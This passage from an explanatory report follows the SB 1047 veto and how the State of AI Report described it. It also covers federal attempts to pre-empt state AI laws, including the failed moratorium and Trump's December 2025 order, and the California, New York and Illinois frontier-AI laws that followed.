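Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. Transformer blamed the technology industry's influence over the Democratic Party. It noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, had reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight came from anonymous supporters of the bill, added that Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office in 2021. It cited a poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

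Wiener objected that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. A bill can have both faults, because a test based on model size can burden harmless uses of a large model and still miss a dangerous small one. The late timing is harder to explain if Newsom's objection was to the bill's design, but he may not have made up his mind. Earlier in September he told the Los Angeles Times that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

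Those who took the veto message at face value could point out that Ng, NetChoice and several members of Congress had made similar arguments for weeks, some of them without an obvious financial interest. Lofgren welcomed the veto, arguing that rules should rest on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Transformer replied that Google was a major donor to her.

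Opponents lobbied heavily and some of them had access to Newsom, but the evidence does not show that he would have signed the bill otherwise. The two explanations also overlap, because lobbyists supply arguments as well as pressure, and a governor who wants to please donors still needs a reason he can give publicly. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that also singles out the developers of the most powerful models. This counts against the first objection in his veto message, since he evidently did not consider that focus a reason to reject every bill.

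### How the State of AI Report described the episode

Eleven days after the veto, Benaich and Chalmers (2024) summarised the bill's history on slide 155 of *State of AI Report*. They wrote that the original draft had alarmed the industry with an unusual method of deciding which models it covered, new reporting, compliance and enforcement measures, and a government body to oversee frontier models. After technology companies, investors and state Democrats objected, they wrote, the legislature amended the bill to remove "the controversial provisions above".

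That is accurate for only one item on their list. The table compares the slide with the final text and with *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, one of the sponsors' lawyers.

| Provision on the slide | What the legislature did |
|---|---|
| Method of deciding which models the bill covered | Removed the performance test in June |
| Reporting | Kept incident reports and annual statements, redirected them to the attorney general, and added publication of safety plans and audit reports |
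| Compliance | Kept safety plans and added yearly outside audits |
| Enforcement | Limited the largest fines to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, but kept injunctions and damages |
| Government body | Abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, but kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine |

The audit requirement is the clearest problem for the slide, because the legislature made it stricter. The California State Assembly committee analysis proposed adding audits from 2028, and the August amendments moved the date up to 2026, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. In his veto message, Newsom described the Board of Frontier Models as a state body that would oversee the development of these models.

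Benaich and Chalmers also wrote that Anthropic and Musk "supported" the amended version. Musk did say that the bill should probably pass, but "supported" is too strong for Anthropic, which saw a likely net benefit and never asked Newsom to sign. Axios wrote that both had "cautiously supported" the bill, and the Air Street newsletter of 31 August had more accurately called Anthropic's change of position grudging. Anthropic did endorse a bill outright a year later, in Anthropic (2025), *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*.

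The slide quotes Newsom correctly on the false sense of security and the risk of curtailing innovation. It leaves out his argument about deployment, his insistence that California must adopt safety protocols, and his view that the state might have to act alone. A reader who knew only the slide would think he was more opposed to regulating frontier models than he said he was. Benaich and Chalmers also did not tell readers on the slide that Air Street had argued against the bill.

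## How has the State of AI Report followed state laws and federal pre-emption since the veto?

Benaich's main public statement on state AI law since 2024 has been a forecast in the October 2025 State of AI Report that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI legislation, and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order two months later, but it did not ban any state law. When the report graded the forecast in October 2026, it found no Supreme Court ruling against the order.

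### What Benaich predicted and what he wanted

In his launch letter for the 2025 edition (Air Street Press, 2025), Benaich shortens the forecast to "Trump bans state AI laws" and leaves out the court ruling. He does not say whether a ban would be good. The rest of the letter's politics section covers Washington's stakes in private companies, exports of American AI technology, the collapse of the network of national AI safety institutes, and Europe's AI Act. He does give an opinion on Europe, writing that it was clear "the continent is being left behind". The site's summary of the edition, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), also treats AI policy as a contest between countries and does not mention state laws.

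Although Air Street had opposed SB 1047, the forecast is not evidence that Benaich wanted Washington to override the states, since its second half predicts that Trump's order would be unlawful. The nearest thing to a preference is in a mid-2026 essay, State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. It calls the existing state laws "a patchwork", a word companies often use when they complain about having to follow many different rules. The essay also describes a federal statute overriding state law as "the durable way" to resolve the question, but this refers to legal strength, and the essay does not ask Congress to pass such a statute.

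Benaich (2026) wrote about federal power over AI companies in *State of AI Report 2026*, his launch text for the next edition, published on 8 October 2026. His main example was a June export directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and it announced on 1 July that it had restored access. Benaich did not discuss state laws in the text, although New York and Illinois had by then followed California in regulating frontier developers. One of the edition's nine new forecasts, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that a state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents, which would be a consumer law, not a safety law.

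### How the moratorium failed

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress failed to act. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Tene writes in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*.

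Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a compromise. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported that the deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and applied it to states that took any of $500 million in new federal AI funding. Blackburn abandoned the deal, arguing that without a federal privacy law it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

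Senators were less united against pre-emption than the vote suggests. Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium, but only after his compromise had collapsed. The moratorium's supporters tried again later in the year through the annual defence bill and failed, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) of 17 December.

### What the December order did

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) quotes its stated aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order set several processes in motion:

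1. The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, that existing federal rules pre-empted it, or that it was unlawful for some other reason.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that it thought the task force should challenge.
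3. The department also had to set new conditions on BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. States with onerous laws would lose access to money left over after building the networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
4. Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had to examine whether federal rules on disclosure and deception could override some state requirements.
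5. White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws conflicting with the order's policy.

The State of AI Report's essay misreads the order's exemptions for laws on child safety, data-centre permits and government procurement. It concludes that they shield such laws from the task force, but they limit only the bill in the fifth step, which must not propose pre-empting laws of those kinds. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over such laws.

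### Why an order cannot erase a state law

The US Constitution makes three kinds of federal law superior to state law: the Constitution itself, treaties and statutes passed by Congress. A president cannot create a statute by signing an order. A federal agency can sometimes pre-empt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. Trump's order therefore left every state AI law in force. To remove one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that it conflicted with existing federal law.

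The argument about interstate commerce is not easy to win. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. California could cite that decision to defend a safety law that treats in-state and out-of-state AI developers alike. The task force could answer that a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard, but a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

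The funding conditions raise another constitutional question, because Congress controls federal spending. If an agency withheld money on grounds that Congress had not authorised, a state could sue and challenge the order directly. Such a suit was more likely to lead to the ruling in the forecast than one brought by the task force, because if the Justice Department sued California and lost, the Supreme Court might uphold California's law without deciding whether Trump's order was constitutional.

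### What followed the order

The task force began work in January 2026. The Commerce Department missed its deadline, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (2026) gave as 11 March. Even so, the threat to broadband money influenced lawmakers in Virginia to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The White House also sent Congress a policy framework in March. In it, the White House asked for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and procurement, according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

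Colorado's AI Act, SB 205, was the only state law the order singled out, as MultiState (2025) noted. The Act required developers and users of AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order claimed that the Act might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had signed the Act with reservations in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it.

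*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws in July still used the Colorado Act as an example, although the state had already repealed it. The State of AI Report's essay also describes Colorado's "comprehensive algorithmic-discrimination rules" as current, and lists them among the most likely early targets for the task force.

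The Justice Department did enter a dispute over a different kind of law in August, when it filed in support of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that a federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban. The essay had expected the task force to begin with broad laws on developers, but this ban applies to one use of AI. The department has since created a second AI task force, separate from the one set up to challenge state laws. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) described in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

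### Was the forecast right?

The forecast contains three claims, and only one had come true when the report graded it.

| Claim | What had happened by October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump issues an executive order on state AI laws | He signed one on 11 December 2025 | Correct |
| The order bans those laws | It set up lawsuits and funding conditions, and the laws stayed in force | Incorrect |
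| The Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | The report identified no such ruling | Incorrect |

The October 2026 edition graded the forecast "Partial", explaining in one line that the order had targeted state laws through litigation and funding pressure, and that no matching Supreme Court decision had appeared. State of AI Report (2026) defines a partial as a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". The grade is defensible by that definition, though this forecast failed two conditions.

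The grade is harder to reconcile with the test the site had published for this forecast a few months earlier. The mid-2026 essay called the forecast "partially resolved" and set out the criteria for the final grade. A Supreme Court ruling against the order or its main applications would make the forecast a hit, and injunctions from lower courts would "argue for a partial". If the task force's suits succeeded, or did not reach the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". No suit had led to such a ruling by October, and the published explanation for the grade does not mention an injunction against the order, so the forecast was a miss by the essay's own test.

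Grading this forecast as a partial rather than a miss makes little difference to the overall record. The report counts a partial as half a hit, so the ten forecasts from 2025 score 45 percent. They would score 40 percent if this one were a miss. The score across all 69 forecasts since 2018 rounds to 57 percent either way. The site advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" because grading involves judgment.

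The first claim deserves some credit because, three months after a 99 to 1 vote, it was not obvious that the White House would try again so soon or that Trump would act without Congress. The claim about the Supreme Court was poorly suited to a twelve-month forecast because a challenge normally goes through a trial court and an appeals court first. The essay concedes that its authors knew about this difficulty when they made the prediction.

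### The state laws that followed SB 1047

During the federal debate over pre-emption, three states passed laws on frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bills pending in July of that year. In California, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was proposing SB 53, which focused on transparency and whistleblower protection. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which at that stage would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. A Michigan Republican had introduced a safety and transparency bill.

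Newsom signed SB 53 that September. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, days after Trump's order, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending act removed the ban on risky releases and brought the law close to California's. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists both New York acts and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as enacted. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The New York details in the table come from a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a payments news site.

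| Law | Takes effect | Main test for coverage | Outside audits | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Never | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Every year from 2026 | Safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties need annual revenue over $500 million | None | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
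| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | None | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Broadly similar to the other two state laws |

Under SB 53's revenue test, a young company that one expensive training run would have brought under SB 1047 has lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the provision that did most to discourage open-weight releases. A developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and follow it, but SB 53 does not forbid the developer to publish a model's parameters.

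Illinois has brought back the yearly audits that were in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks, found growing agreement on the broad outline of frontier AI regulation but continued disagreement among states and countries on definitions and scope. It warned that such details have often held up legislation.

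### How many state AI laws are there?

Counts of state AI laws for the same year differ because organisations define an AI law differently. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, counted 159 for 2025. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a Stanford University report that counted 150. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted 136, up from 99 the year before, but its broad definition includes laws that set up study committees. Only 26 of the 136 placed broad mandates on private companies.

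The smallest count comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which followed only measures that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 such bills in 42 states, of which 20 had passed. Politicians who refer to a thousand state AI laws are usually counting introduced bills, most of which fail.

The order does not seem to have slowed the states much. Goodwin reported more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration in 2026. Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 new laws in 29 states by 1 July. It suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

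### What is pending in Congress

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and its members disagree about whether a federal law should replace the state ones. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A ban worded that way would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 more directly than it would threaten state laws on how employers or hospitals use AI.

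The main federal proposals at the start of December 2026 would instead leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer compared three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which SB 1047 never required. None of the three has become law.
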